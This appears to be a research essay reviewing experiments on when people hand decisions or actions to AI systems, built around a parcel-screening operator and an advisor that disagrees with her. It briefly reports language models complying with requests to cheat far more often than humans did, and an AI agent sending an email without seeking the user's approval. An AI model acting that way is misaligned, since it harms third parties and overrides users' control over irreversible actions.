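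The evidence is mixed on whether confident people delegate less. They did in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues. In the bargaining games, however, participants who wanted no AI at all started with the lowest average confidence (3.63 out of 5), and those who preferred the Delegate started with the highest (4.25). These averages are imprecise, and participants were rating their confidence in playing the game well, which may have included playing with help. Still, the results suggest that some people refuse AI for reasons other than thinking they can do better alone.

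People can also miss control after giving it up. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science undergraduates to complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can edit files, run commands and send messages on a user's computer. One task was to have the agent write and send an email to a professor. The agent did so without showing a preview, so it both decided on the wording and sent the email.

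All 20 students named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the task. On a five-point scale, their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. Their trust in the agent was 3.10 for the email and at least 3.80 for the others. The researchers call this reaction delegation regret, which means regretting that the agent acted without approval, even when its work is acceptable. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written but still thought it should have waited for a review.

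The researchers suggest that the students objected because an email can't be recalled and someone else will read it. High stakes alone did not lead to the same objection. When the agent had to find the right version of an assignment to submit, which the researchers considered the most consequential task, the wish for approval was only 2.40. But in that task the agent only identified the file and left the student to act on the answer, so the two tasks differed in whether the agent took the action itself as well as in whether someone else would see the result. The students also rated the email task as the least successful of the five (3.70 out of 5, against 4.30 or more), so some of the regret may have been about quality.

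No version of the email task included a preview, so the experiment cannot show how much regret a preview would have prevented. The students also had to use the agent, so their answers describe how people feel about delegated execution, not how often they would choose it. Still, they asked for a chance to approve the email, not to press "send" themselves. If that is what people want, the operator may have little objection to a system that enters a classification she has already chosen.

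### Responsibility

Delegating can also spare a person blame. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested whether delegating to a machine protects people from blame better than delegating to another human. Participants solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether another player's pay would depend on their own answers or on an agent's. For some, the agent was a fellow participant, and for others it was an algorithm the researchers had programmed to perform as well as the people in the room. Participants who delegated handed over a decision, with no further action to carry out. The player whose pay was at stake could then reward or punish the person who had made the choice.

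When delegation turned out badly, others treated delegators significantly more leniently if the agent was a machine. When it turned out well, the kind of agent made no difference. Yet people did not delegate significantly more often to the machine than to a person. Apparently they did not foresee the leniency, so it could not motivate them. They seemed to choose according to what they expected to be best for the other player. Participants might have learned to exploit the leniency if they had seen how others reacted to failures, but this experiment did not test that.

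A person may also want to feel less responsible. Psychologists study this as part of the sense of agency, the experience of causing something through one's own action. Researchers can measure it explicitly, by asking people how much control or responsibility they felt, or implicitly, usually through their perception of time. In the implicit test, a participant presses a key, hears a tone a moment later and estimates the delay. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when something else moved their finger, so researchers take a shorter estimate as a sign of stronger agency. Not everyone accepts this interpretation, because believing that one event caused another may be enough to make them seem closer in time.

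The two kinds of measure can give conflicting results. Salatino and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, had military cadets play drone operators who decided whether to launch an attack, with or without input from an AI. The cadets reported less responsibility when an AI was involved, but the implicit measure indicated a stronger sense of agency in morally difficult situations. They had delegated neither the decision nor its execution. Advice alone may therefore make people feel less responsible, in which case operators could feel some relief from responsibility without delegating the action.

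Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, studied delegation in a moral choice with real consequences. Participants chose between two donations for the researchers to make in their name: $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria, or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers carried out the choices of one participant in ten. Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision, some to an AI and others to another participant, knowing they would never learn which donation was made. Those who delegated handed over both the decision and the click that entered it, but the researchers made the payment either way.

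In the first study, 17% of participants who could delegate to an AI did so, compared with 6.75% of those who could delegate to a person. Most of the 800 participants were students at a technical university, but the difference also appeared among roughly 4,800 people in Germany and the United States (27.8% compared with 18.3%). The researchers told participants nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was.

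The reasons people gave in the first study point to accuracy more than responsibility. The percentages work out to 68 people who delegated to the AI and 27 who delegated to a person. Of the 68, 30 wrote that the AI would make a better decision, while only one of the 27 wrote this about the other participant. Thirteen people who delegated to the AI and 12 who delegated to a person wanted to pass on responsibility. Beliefs, or claimed beliefs, about the quality of the decision thus account for about 70% of the difference between the two groups (29 of the 41 extra people who delegated to the AI).

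Hüholt and Szech suspect that this belief is partly an excuse. Nobody can easily verify how well an AI makes moral decisions, so people can believe whatever makes delegating look justified. To test this, they made the choice hypothetical for half of the participants in their second study, so that this group had little responsibility to avoid.

| | Hypothetical choice | Real choice |
|---|---|---|
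| Delegated when an AI was available | 25.9% | 29.7% |
| Delegated when a person was available | 20.7% | 15.9% |
| Rating of AI's ability when an AI was available (out of 5) | 2.63 | 2.81 |
| Rating of AI's ability when a person was available (out of 5) | 2.47 | 2.47 |

When decisions had real consequences, people delegated more to the AI and less to the other participant. They also rated AI's ability to make such decisions more highly, but only if they had the option of delegating to an AI. People were randomly assigned to groups, so their earlier opinions of AI can't explain this pattern. It would be expected if people adjust their beliefs to suit themselves.

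The adjustment is small, however, at about a sixth of a standard deviation, and even the highest average is below the midpoint of the scale. (Hüholt and Szech also describe delegation to AI as 40% less likely in hypothetical choices. That number comes from an odds ratio that compares the change for AI with the opposite change for people. The share delegating to the AI was only about 13% lower.)

The real and hypothetical versions also differed in the effort they required. Participants who kept the real decision had 20 seconds to choose a charity, while those in the hypothetical version never had to choose one. The wish to avoid that effort might explain why delegation to the AI rose, but it should also have increased delegation to a person, which fell. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people feel a duty to decide for themselves when the alternative is another human, who is no better placed to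 judge than they are.

People who delegated also reported feeling less responsible, by 0.76 points on a five-point scale and by a further 0.24 if they had delegated to the AI. Delegating may have lowered their sense of responsibility, or people who wanted less responsibility may have been more likely to delegate. In the second study, 41.0% of those who found the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 16.8% of those who found it very easy. They rated the difficulty after deciding, so it is also unclear which caused which.

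These results seem to conflict with a well-known claim in Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018). People who read short written vignettes about moral decisions in driving, medicine, law and the military disliked the idea of a machine making these decisions, even when its decision led to a good outcome. Bigman and Gray attribute this aversion to the belief that machines can't fully think or feel.

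Hüholt and Szech do not refute the claim in general, since more than 70% of their participants kept the decision when they could have delegated it to an AI. Their results do contradict the assumption that people who want to hand off a moral decision will prefer to give it to a human. The difference between real and hypothetical choices can't fully explain the disagreement, because people delegated more to the AI even in the hypothetical version.

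Three other differences could explain it. Readers of a vignette only judge who ought to decide, whereas people facing the donation choice can escape an unwelcome task by delegating it. The human in a vignette is often a professional such as a doctor, while the human in the donation experiment was a random participant with no special knowledge. Both donations also help children, so the AI could hardly do anything terrible. Like the donor, an operator deciding whether to let software classify a parcel can hand off her own task, but a serious mistake could hurt someone, as in the vignettes. The donation result may therefore overstate how readily she would delegate.

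Letting a machine carry out a wrongdoing can also give a person moral distance from it, so that the act feels less like her own. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this by showing participants ten rolls of a die and paying them one cent for each point reported, so they could earn the most by falsely reporting a six every time. In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others had to let a machine do it.

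Participants delegated more or less of the decision depending on the kind of instructions the machine accepted. In one version, they specified exactly what it should report for each possible roll, so they decided everything in advance and delegated only execution. In another, they chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from. In a third, they set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In these last two versions, the machine filled in the details, so participants also delegated part of the decision.

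About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they gave a machine exact rules, about 75% asked for honest reports, even though they had to spell out any lie. This drop surprised the researchers, and of all these experiments, it comes closest to isolating the effect of having a machine carry out one's own decision. The rate fell to about 50% with examples and about 15% with the dial. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions let people profit from cheating without stating it outright.

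This decline may be so steep partly because of how the researchers counted honesty. Only one of the dial's seven settings qualified as honest, so someone choosing at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. Participants who reported the rolls themselves had to misstate at least one to count as cheating. But Köbis and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they compared the size of the reported numbers, so the counting rule can't explain the whole effect.

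People requested about as much cheating through written instructions as through exact rules, roughly 25%. In the die task, the researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. In a task about declaring taxable income, the difference was 2 percentage points. But when the instructions called for full cheating, the language models complied in roughly 60% to 95% of cases, depending on the task, while human agents complied in about 25% to 40%. The models were GPT-4 and others released by the end of 2024, so newer ones may respond differently.

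In a second study by Köbis and colleagues, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did so whichever kind of instruction was available, although the researchers had predicted that more would delegate when they could give vague instructions. Moral distance changed what people asked the machine to do, but had no visible effect on how many delegated. In the later experiments with written instructions, participants both did the task and delegated it. Afterward, 74% of them said they would rather do it themselves in future, as did a majority of those who had cheated.

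## Whether disagreement makes people hand over the action

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether an AI advisor's disagreement makes people hand over the action. Such a test would randomly assign the advisor to agree or disagree with people's initial choices, then let them either carry out the final choice themselves or have the system do it. It would also measure attitudes toward robots and AI, and trait compliance (a stable tendency to go along with requests), to learn who hands over the action.

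Several experiments either vary whether a machine disagrees with people or let people delegate action to it, but not both. Holbrook and colleagues randomized the robot's disagreement in their drone mission, but participants always carried out the action themselves, whether firing or withdrawing. Zhu and colleagues let players of a trading game hand their moves to an AI, but did not vary whether it agreed with them.

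In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 players recruited from a chess club each played with an AI teammate, splitting every turn between them. In the "brain" role, the player named a type of piece, such as a knight, and the AI made a move with a piece of that type. In the "hand" role, the AI named the type and the player made the move. Players could change roles every turn, but over more than 1,100 turns they usually kept the same role. In interviews, many said that naming the piece type gave them more control, even though the AI then made the move. So people who want control over a task don't always want to carry it out themselves.

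But a knight can often go to several squares, so the AI made part of the decision as well as carrying it out. Players also picked their role before the AI had proposed anything, so there was nothing to disagree about.

### The nearest experiment

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* comes closest to addressing this question. Park and colleagues asked people which AI advisors they would consult and which they would allow to act. The advisors differed in whether they recommended the option that a participant's values favoured and in the reasons they gave.

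Participants first completed a 21-item questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each of which set two values against each other. In one, the choice was between going to a close friend's birthday party and staying home to prepare for a work presentation, which sets care for others against achievement. Park and colleagues looked up which of the two values a participant had scored higher on and treated the matching option as the one that person favoured. For someone who puts care first, three chatbots then gave this advice:

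- The fully aligned advisor recommended the party, because being there shows that you care about your friend.
- The decision-aligned advisor also recommended the party, but because attending demonstrates competence and strengthens your reputation.
- The reason-aligned advisor recommended staying home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

Each chatbot kept its role through all eight dilemmas. After each dilemma, participants said which of the three they would want to ask about a similar decision. They chose the reason-aligned advisor 40% of the time, the fully aligned one 31% and the decision-aligned one 29%. Only the reason-aligned advisor recommended against the option participants' values favoured. It gave the same kind of reasons as the fully aligned advisor, so its lead of 8.3 percentage points over that advisor (p = .006) seems to come from the recommendation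 itself. Park and colleagues suggest that people wanted an alternative to consider, but did not measure whether anyone reconsidered.

That preference disappeared once participants turned to new tasks, where they could also refuse all three advisors.

| What the advisor would do | Refused all advisors | Fully aligned minus reason-aligned, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Give advice on a similar dilemma | Could not refuse | −8.3 (−13.7 to −2.7) |
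| Give advice on a new task | 12% | +6.7 (−2.8 to +16.1) |
| Draft a message for review | 27% | +8.9 (−2.3 to +20.1) |
| Act for the participant | 38% | +1.6 (−9.6 to +12.9) |

Averaged over the new tasks, preferences moved 12.9 points toward the fully aligned advisor (p = .001). Park and colleagues describe this as a shift toward such advisors when an AI gets more autonomy. Their results don't support that reading very well, because the shift had already happened when participants were only asking for advice on a new task, and the gap was smallest for acting. They acknowledge that other things changed at the same time, such as participants no longer being able to see what the advisors would recommend.

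Earlier disagreement made no visible difference to which advisor people picked to act for them. The two advisors that had recommended the favoured option together received about two-thirds of the choices, as would happen if people picked at random among the three. The interval is wide, though, so the study could have missed a preference of 10 points in either direction.

This does not test disagreement in the sense used here, for three reasons. Participants never recorded what they would do in each dilemma, and someone who scores high on care might still stay home to work. Everyone saw all three advisors, so there was no group whose advisor had always agreed with them, and it is unknown whether such a group would have refused less than 38% of the time. The hypothetical tasks also did not separate deciding from acting.

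The study did not measure trait compliance or general attitudes toward AI. Its closest result is that people who ranked one value far above the other more often refused to consult any advisor (a correlation of .23) and to let any advisor draft (.29). The correlation for refusing to let any advisor act was weaker and not statistically significant (.14).

### The case for an increase

Without a direct test, the argument that disagreement increases delegation depends on three linked claims: disagreement makes the operator less sure of her answer, being less sure makes her see the system as the better judge of the parcel, and she will let the system act if she thinks it judges better.

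The drone mission supports the first claim, since participants lost some confidence even when they kept their answer against the robot's. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan experiment led by Atakan Atamer and Olivia Pinto. Its 482 American participants each took a side in an interpersonal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a cheating partner, and then read an AI reply that supported or challenged their reasoning. Support made them more confident but, unlike in the drone mission, a challenge did not significantly reduce their confidence. Perhaps people find it easier to doubt their memory of a picture than their view about forgiveness.

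The Michigan result is still consistent with a weaker version of the claim. If agreement raises people's confidence and disagreement doesn't change it, people will be less confident after disagreement than after agreement.

Biswas and colleagues linked low self-confidence to delegating decisions, which fits the second claim. In the drone mission, participants who kept their answer gained about 16 points of confidence out of 100 after agreement and lost about 9 after disagreement, a gap of 25. If the operator delegates half the time after agreement, Biswas and colleagues' coefficient of −1.54 for self-confidence implies that a 25-point drop would raise this to about 60%. But the same regression implies that a 20-point fall in her belief in the AI would cancel the increase. The calculation also treats confidence in a single answer as confidence in one's ability at a task, so it gives only a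 rough idea of the effect's size.

Would her opinion of the system fall? When two options are available and she and the system pick different ones, one of them must be wrong, but she can't tell which. Her opinion should fall most for whichever of the two she knew less about. Suppose she knows from long experience that she is right on 70% of parcels. The system is new, and she considers it equally likely to be 90% accurate or to be guessing, so her average estimate of its accuracy is also 70%. If their errors are independent, a 90% accurate system would disagree with her on 34% of parcels and a guessing one on 50%. After one disagreement,

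chance that the system is the accurate kind = 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.50) ≈ 40%

This lowers her estimate of its accuracy from 70% to 66%, whereas one agreement would have raised it to 73%.

A trainee could be in the opposite position, knowing that the system is right 70% of the time but not whether she herself is 90% accurate or guessing. After a disagreement, the same calculation lowers her estimate of her own accuracy to 66% and leaves her estimate of the system's accuracy unchanged. The argument that disagreement increases delegation therefore applies much better to a novice with a proven system than to an expert with a new one.

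The third claim is the weakest, because people often accept a system's judgment without wanting it to act. In the experiment by Pochampally and colleagues, most of the students who objected when an AI agent sent their email without asking still rated the email's content as adequate or good. When the agent correctly identified the final version of an assignment, students said they would check by hand before going ahead, because the consequences of a mistake would be too serious.

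A meta-analysis summarised by the American Marketing Association found that people who only evaluate advice consider an AI's as valid as a human's, but people who have to decide whether to follow it prefer the human's. This finding concerns whose advice people prefer rather than whether they let a machine act for them, but it suggests that a good opinion of a machine's advice weakens when something depends on it.

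The AI's disagreement also need not make the operator hand over the action. If it convinces her that the parcel is suspect, she can change her decision and press the button herself.

### Blame for overruling the advisor

Disagreement also changes what happens to the operator if she is wrong. If she keeps "clear" and the parcel turns out to be dangerous, investigators can see that the software warned her.

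Radiologists face the same situation when they read scans alongside an AI. In one experiment, more than 1,300 American adults acted as mock jurors and read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. According to AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, the abnormality was either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and five versions of the case varied whether an AI had also read the scan and whether its result matched the radiologist's. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants considered radiologists more culpable when the AI had found what they missed. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, warned that this could leave a radiologist worse off than if they had missed the abnormality with no AI involved.

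AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that the extra blame shrank when the researchers told jurors the AI's error rates. This makes sense because a juror who knows that a system raises many false alarms can see why a careful radiologist might dismiss one.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation of standard or unusual care, and the patient was then harmed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, write that American evidence shows lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI advice. They add that this may not hold where court-appointed experts determine liability.

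Someone who wants to avoid blame may therefore follow an advisor she doubts. Suppose a wrong answer brings her two units of blame if she overruled the advisor and one unit if she followed it, and let r be the chance that the advisor is right. Overruling it costs her 2r on average and following it costs 1 − r, so following is safer whenever

2r > 1 − r, that is, r > 1/3

If the blame were equal, the threshold would be 1/2. The extra blame makes it safer for her to enter "suspect" even if she thinks the advisor is somewhat more likely to be wrong than right.

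But this is a reason to switch her answer, and she can do that and still press the button herself. If she keeps "clear" and has the system enter it, she has still overruled the warning. Delegating the action helps her only if people blame her less because a machine acted. Feier and colleagues found that people were more lenient toward those who delegated to a machine with bad results, but the delegators apparently had not expected this leniency.

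Leniency may not help much in court, either. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 American mock jurors divided the fault for an incident among the victim, the AI's user, whoever deployed it, and the AI itself. A third of them assigned some fault to the AI. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and divided the fault again. The AI's share often went to the victim and the user, so an operator who expects the AI to take the blame could still end up with some of it.

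A better way for the operator to protect herself may be to look at the image again after a disagreement, whoever then presses the button. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up by the team behind the radiology experiment, in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice and made the same mistake. Applying this result to the operator assumes that jurors would treat parcel screening the same way.

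All of these jurors already knew about the mistake when they judged it. None of the experiments tested whether people at work expect such blame, or whether expecting it changes what they hand over to machines.

### The case for a decrease

The operator may take the disagreement as a sign that the software is wrong. Psychologists have found that people can be unforgiving of machine errors. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) defines algorithm aversion as the tendency to distrust or reject an algorithm's advice even when it has proved better than human judgment. It cites a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, which concluded that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarizes later research as finding that people often expect algorithms to be nearly perfect and quickly lose trust in them after even a minor error.

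However, when the screen shows "suspect" and the operator disagrees, she will count this as a software error only if she is sure that the parcel is clear. This account therefore predicts a decrease mainly among confident people and on easy images. That fits the finding, also reported in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, that algorithm aversion is often stronger among experts.

Some researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" more broadly. Kahn and colleagues counted any failure to follow correct advice, so their measure can't distinguish people who had lost trust in the AI from people who felt sure of their own answer.

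Recent studies dispute the idea that people are automatically averse to algorithms, as Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) point out in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, their study of how people trade control over a decision against a better outcome. The usual remedy for aversion also involves giving people control. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who can adjust a model's suggestions feel they can correct its errors. A system that enters whatever the operator finally decides gives her complete control over the output, so she has little reason to avoid it even after a suspected mistake.

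Disagreement might instead suggest that the system has different priorities. Its designers may have set it to flag anything doubtful because they consider a missed weapon far worse than a delayed parcel, while the operator gives delays more weight. The system and the operator could then read the image the same way and still classify it differently.

The Michigan experiment offers the clearest sign that disagreement makes people less willing to hand over the action. Participants whose reasoning the AI challenged saw it as more machine-like and less able to understand emotions, and were less interested in using AI for similar conversations. However, the researchers measured interest in future conversations and did not offer to let the AI do anything for participants.

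This seems to conflict with Park and colleagues' finding that people preferred an advisor that recommended against their favoured option. One possible explanation is that the reason-aligned advisor in Park's study appealed to participants' values, while the Michigan AI challenged their reasoning. People may be willing to hear a different conclusion from an advisor that seems to share their values. Nobody has tested this by comparing the two kinds of challenge on the same dilemmas.

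Agreement doesn't guarantee trust in a machine's values either. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of moral advice in a military setting, some participants doubted a robot's moral judgment even when its advice matched their own view. One wrote, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness." If people already doubt the moral judgment of a machine that agrees with them, they have less trust to lose when it disagrees.

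Experiments on gambling suggest that people's reaction to a bad result depends on what they think an algorithm is designed to do. TWI Kreuzlingen, a Swiss economics institute, summarises research in which people could let an algorithm choose lotteries for them. Most were happy to delegate to an algorithm that maximised the expected payoff, but clearly fewer delegated to one that inferred their preferences from earlier choices. After winning nothing, people were more likely to abandon the algorithm that inferred their preferences, but not the one that maximised the payoff. Perhaps they blamed bad luck when they knew the algorithm's rule, but otherwise suspected that it had inferred their preferences wrongly. These participants delegated a decision rather than an action, and they were reacting to a poor result, not to an algorithm that disagreed with them.

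Finally, the operator may resist because she feels pushed. Psychologists call this reactance, which *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* describes as a response to a perceived threat to one's freedom to decide. A system that repeats its objection, or that will act in ten seconds unless she stops it, may feel more threatening than a single word on a screen. The drone robot repeated its view just before participants decided whether to fire, yet in most disagreements they still acted against their own first identification, so any pressure they felt usually didn't make them resist.

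### How the terms of the handover change the predictions

Whether these accounts conflict depends on what the system will do once the operator lets it press the button. The table compares handovers after disagreement, when the operator first chooses "clear" and the system recommends "suspect", with handovers after agreement.

| Effect of disagreement on the operator | System enters her final choice | System enters its own recommendation | System decides afresh |
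|---|---|---|---|
| She doubts her own judgment | Little change | More handovers, if she comes to prefer "suspect" | More handovers |
| She fears blame for overruling it | Little change, since entering "clear" still overrules it | More handovers, though switching would protect her as well | More handovers, if others hold the system responsible for the decision |
| She thinks it made a mistake | Little change | Fewer handovers | Fewer handovers, unless a second scan could correct it |
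| She thinks it has different priorities | Fewer handovers only if she doubts it will enter "clear" | Fewer handovers | Fewer handovers, even with a second scan |
| She feels pressured | Unclear | Fewer handovers | Fewer handovers |

The effect of pressure is unclear in the first arrangement. Making the system enter the answer it advised against could restore the operator's feeling of being in charge, but she might equally want nothing more to do with the system.

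Only an arrangement in which the system enters the operator's final choice isolates execution, and none of the accounts gives a strong reason to expect disagreement to change whether she delegates there. Even if she thinks the software is bad at reading X-rays, it can still enter her choice. An unsure operator might still prefer that the machine do it, so that the choice feels less like her own. This would be a milder form of the moral distance that Köbis and colleagues studied in cheating.

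When the system enters only its own recommendation, the share of operators who switch to its answer can limit handovers after disagreement. Suppose operators hand over 50% of the time after agreement and switch to "suspect" in 40% of disagreements. If those who still believe the parcel is clear refuse to let the system enter "suspect", handovers after disagreement cannot exceed 40%. The handover rate can rise above 50% only if some operators let the system enter "suspect" while still believing the parcel is clear.

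The accounts conflict most when the system makes a new decision. An operator who has lost confidence in herself gets a second judgment from a machine she now rates above herself, while one who has lost confidence in the machine has even less reason to let it choose when she doesn't know what it will enter. Both reactions could occur in the same depot, so an average over all operators might show no change.

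### Why records of real use would mislead

A depot manager might try to answer the question by using the system's logs to compare how often operators handed over after disagreement and after agreement. Differences in image difficulty could badly distort this comparison.

Suppose an operator handles 100 easy parcels and 100 hard ones. The system disagrees with her on 10 of the easy parcels and 50 of the hard ones. She hands over 10% of the easy parcels and 40% of the hard ones, whether or not the system disagrees.

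| | Disagreements | Handed over | Agreements | Handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy parcels | 10 | 1 (10%) | 90 | 9 (10%) |
| Hard parcels | 50 | 20 (40%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| All parcels | 60 | 21 (35%) | 140 | 29 (21%) |

Disagreement has no effect on her, by construction. Yet in the bottom row she hands over 35% of parcels after disagreement and only 21% after agreement, because most disagreements involve hard parcels, which she likes to hand over anyway.

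The error can also go the other way. If she prefers to deal with hard parcels herself, and hands over 40% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, then with the same disagreements she hands over 15% of parcels after disagreement and 29% after agreement. The manager would then wrongly conclude that disagreement makes her less likely to hand parcels over.

Differences between people can create the same illusion. If the two rows stand for parcels handled by an experienced operator and by a trainee, the trainee both disagrees with the system more and hands over more, and the totals are unchanged.

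A study of quiz teams shows how difficulty gets mixed up with disagreement in practice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams could revise their answers with the help of two AI agents, which agreed with each other in 55% of the 682 cases analysed. When the agents disagreed, teams faced harder choices and more often failed to use AI help that would have improved their answer. The disagreement may have made them wary, or the questions on which the agents disagreed may have been harder to begin with. (This was disagreement between two AIs, so it does not reveal how teams respond when an AI contradicts them.)

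The manager could compare only parcels of equal difficulty, but this requires a good measure of how hard each image is for each operator. Randomizing the advice removes the need for that measure. If the system disagreed on a random half of the easy parcels and a random half of the hard ones, the operator in the first example would hand over 25% of parcels whether the system agreed or disagreed.

An advisor that randomly contradicts people on half of the easy images soon looks incompetent. Disagreeing on only one in five images of each kind, for example, would make it more believable. Even then, a disagreement over an obvious image will look like a software mistake, while one over a blurred image may make the operator doubt herself. An experiment that reported only the average could miss a decrease in delegation on obvious images and an increase on blurred ones.

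## Compliance as a predictor of handing over

An average can also hide differences between people. An operator who hates arguments might let the software press the button as soon as it contradicts her, while a more stubborn colleague keeps pressing it himself. If so, a questionnaire about compliance should help predict who hands over. But researchers use "compliance" for several different things, and someone can be high in one and low in another.

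### Three meanings of compliance

Personality psychologists use "compliance" to mean a stable tendency to go along with requests and avoid confrontation. Hang, Gudjonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the Gudjonsson compliance scale*, distinguish this trait from situational compliance, which is how a person responds in a particular situation. Here, "compliant behaviour" means situational compliance. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, often use "compliance" more narrowly, to mean responding when an automated system raises an alarm. They contrast it with reliance, which means taking no action while the alarm is silent.

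Suppose the parcel operator finds it hard to refuse anyone and scores high on the trait. One afternoon she refuses her supervisor's request to stay late because she has to collect her son, so her behaviour on that occasion is not compliant. Her compliance with alarms is also low, because she has learned that many of the software's "suspect" warnings are false and overrules a lot of them. The man at the next belt argues with the supervisor every week and scores low on the trait, yet he treats every flagged parcel as suspect because a false alarm takes up only a minute of his time.

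Defining compliance as responding to alarms also leaves out some disagreements. If the operator chooses "suspect" and the software displays "clear", she can follow its recommendation, but there is no alarm to comply with. Someone who always responds to warnings may be much less willing to switch when the software displays "clear".

### How the questionnaire works

The Gudjonsson Compliance Scale measures the trait. The forensic psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson developed it mainly to identify people who might give in under police questioning and confess falsely. People mark 20 statements as true or false and get a point for each compliant answer. Ten statements concern difficulty with pressure and conflict, such as "I give in easily to people when I am pressured." Five concern eagerness to please and to do what others expect. The other five have no clear common theme, and "false" is the compliant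 answer for three of them.

Gudjonsson, Giostra and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility*, report that when adults took the original questionnaire twice, one to three months apart, their two scores correlated at .88, which is high enough to call compliance a stable trait. The questionnaire's internal consistency, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the answers to different statements go together, was lower, at .71.

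Some of the statements don't suit the parcel depot well. One is about accepting what people say when uncertain. That is good judgment for an operator with a blurred image and an accurate advisor, so a link between operators' total scores and their switch rates wouldn't show that they had given in to pressure. Another statement is "Disagreeing with people often takes more time than it is worth." An operator might well think this when the software contradicts her, but Hang and colleagues dropped it from their Chinese version because it was only weakly related to the other statements. At least among their students, giving way to save time seems to be different from giving way out of fear.

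Gudjonsson and colleagues also distinguish compliance from suggestibility: a suggestible person accepts what someone tells them, whereas a compliant person can go along with it without believing it. To measure suggestibility, an interviewer reads out a short story and asks 20 questions about it, 15 of them misleading. The interviewer then criticises the person's answers and repeats the questions. Researchers count how many misleading questions the person accepts and how many answers the person changes after the criticism.

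People who scored higher on compliance also tended to accept misleading questions and to change their answers after criticism. The correlations were .40 and .53 among 119 adults, and .50 and .17 among 454 Italian children aged 10 to 15. Compliance scores therefore predict how people behave in an interview, though not equally well in both groups. Changing an answer after criticism resembles revising one after an AI advisor disagrees, except that a human applies the pressure and doesn't recommend a particular answer.

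Gudjonsson and colleagues also asked the children to recall the story a week later, and counted the false details they had picked up from the questions. This count correlated only .12 with compliance, as one would expect if compliant children often say yes without changing what they believe. But the children recalled fewer than one such detail on average, which leaves little variation for any questionnaire to predict.

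An operator who switches to "suspect" may therefore have changed her mind or only complied. An experimenter could try to tell which by showing her the images again after her shift, without the software's answers, and paying her for accuracy. If she only complied, she should go back to "clear".

In Holbrook and colleagues' drone mission, the laboratory participants who switched their answers lost almost no confidence. This looks more like belief than mere compliance, although they may have wanted their confidence ratings to fit the answers they had just given.

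### Why a compliant person might still press the button

Compliance is most directly relevant to whether operators revise their judgment, because an operator who switches to "suspect" has already fully followed the software's advice, no matter who then presses the button.

Compliant operators may still seem more willing to hand over if the system enters only its own recommendation. Suppose people with high compliance scores switch to "suspect" in 60% of disagreements and people with low scores in 20%. Both groups let the system enter "suspect" half the time when they switch, and never when they don't. High scorers then hand over after 30% of disagreements and low scorers after 10%, even though both groups are equally willing to let a machine carry out a choice they have accepted.

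If the system enters the operator's final choice, this difference disappears. Compliance can then predict delegation only if handing over itself matters to a compliant person.

When the software has contradicted a person, she might experience giving up the button as one more concession, perhaps made instead of changing her answer.

She might also hand over to avoid a confrontation. Pressing "clear" beneath a warning that reads "suspect" could feel like defying someone, and letting the system enter "clear" would spare her that. But handing over could just as easily feel worse, because she would be ordering the system to do what it had advised against. A compliant operator who kept her answer might then hand over less often than other people.

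Or she might think that the system or the people who installed it want her to hand over. If the screen asks "Let the system enter this?", saying yes is going along with a request, which is what the trait is about, whether or not the system disagreed with her.

Each of these readings predicts a different pattern of data when the system enters the operator's final choice:

| What handing over means to a compliant person | How high scorers should differ from low scorers | What should change the difference |
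|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | They switch more often but hand over equally often | Nothing about the offer |
| Yielding | They hand over more after disagreement, but not after agreement | A repeated objection should increase it |
| Avoiding confrontation | They hand over more, or less, when they have kept their answer against the advisor's | Removing the warning before the offer should reduce it |
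| Doing what the system wants | They hand over more after agreement and disagreement alike | Asking people to press the button themselves should reverse it |

The last pattern is the easiest to test, because an experimenter can randomize the wording of the offer. If high scorers hand over more when the offer is worded as an invitation to do so, and less when it is worded as a request to press the button themselves, they are responding to the request and not to the machine.

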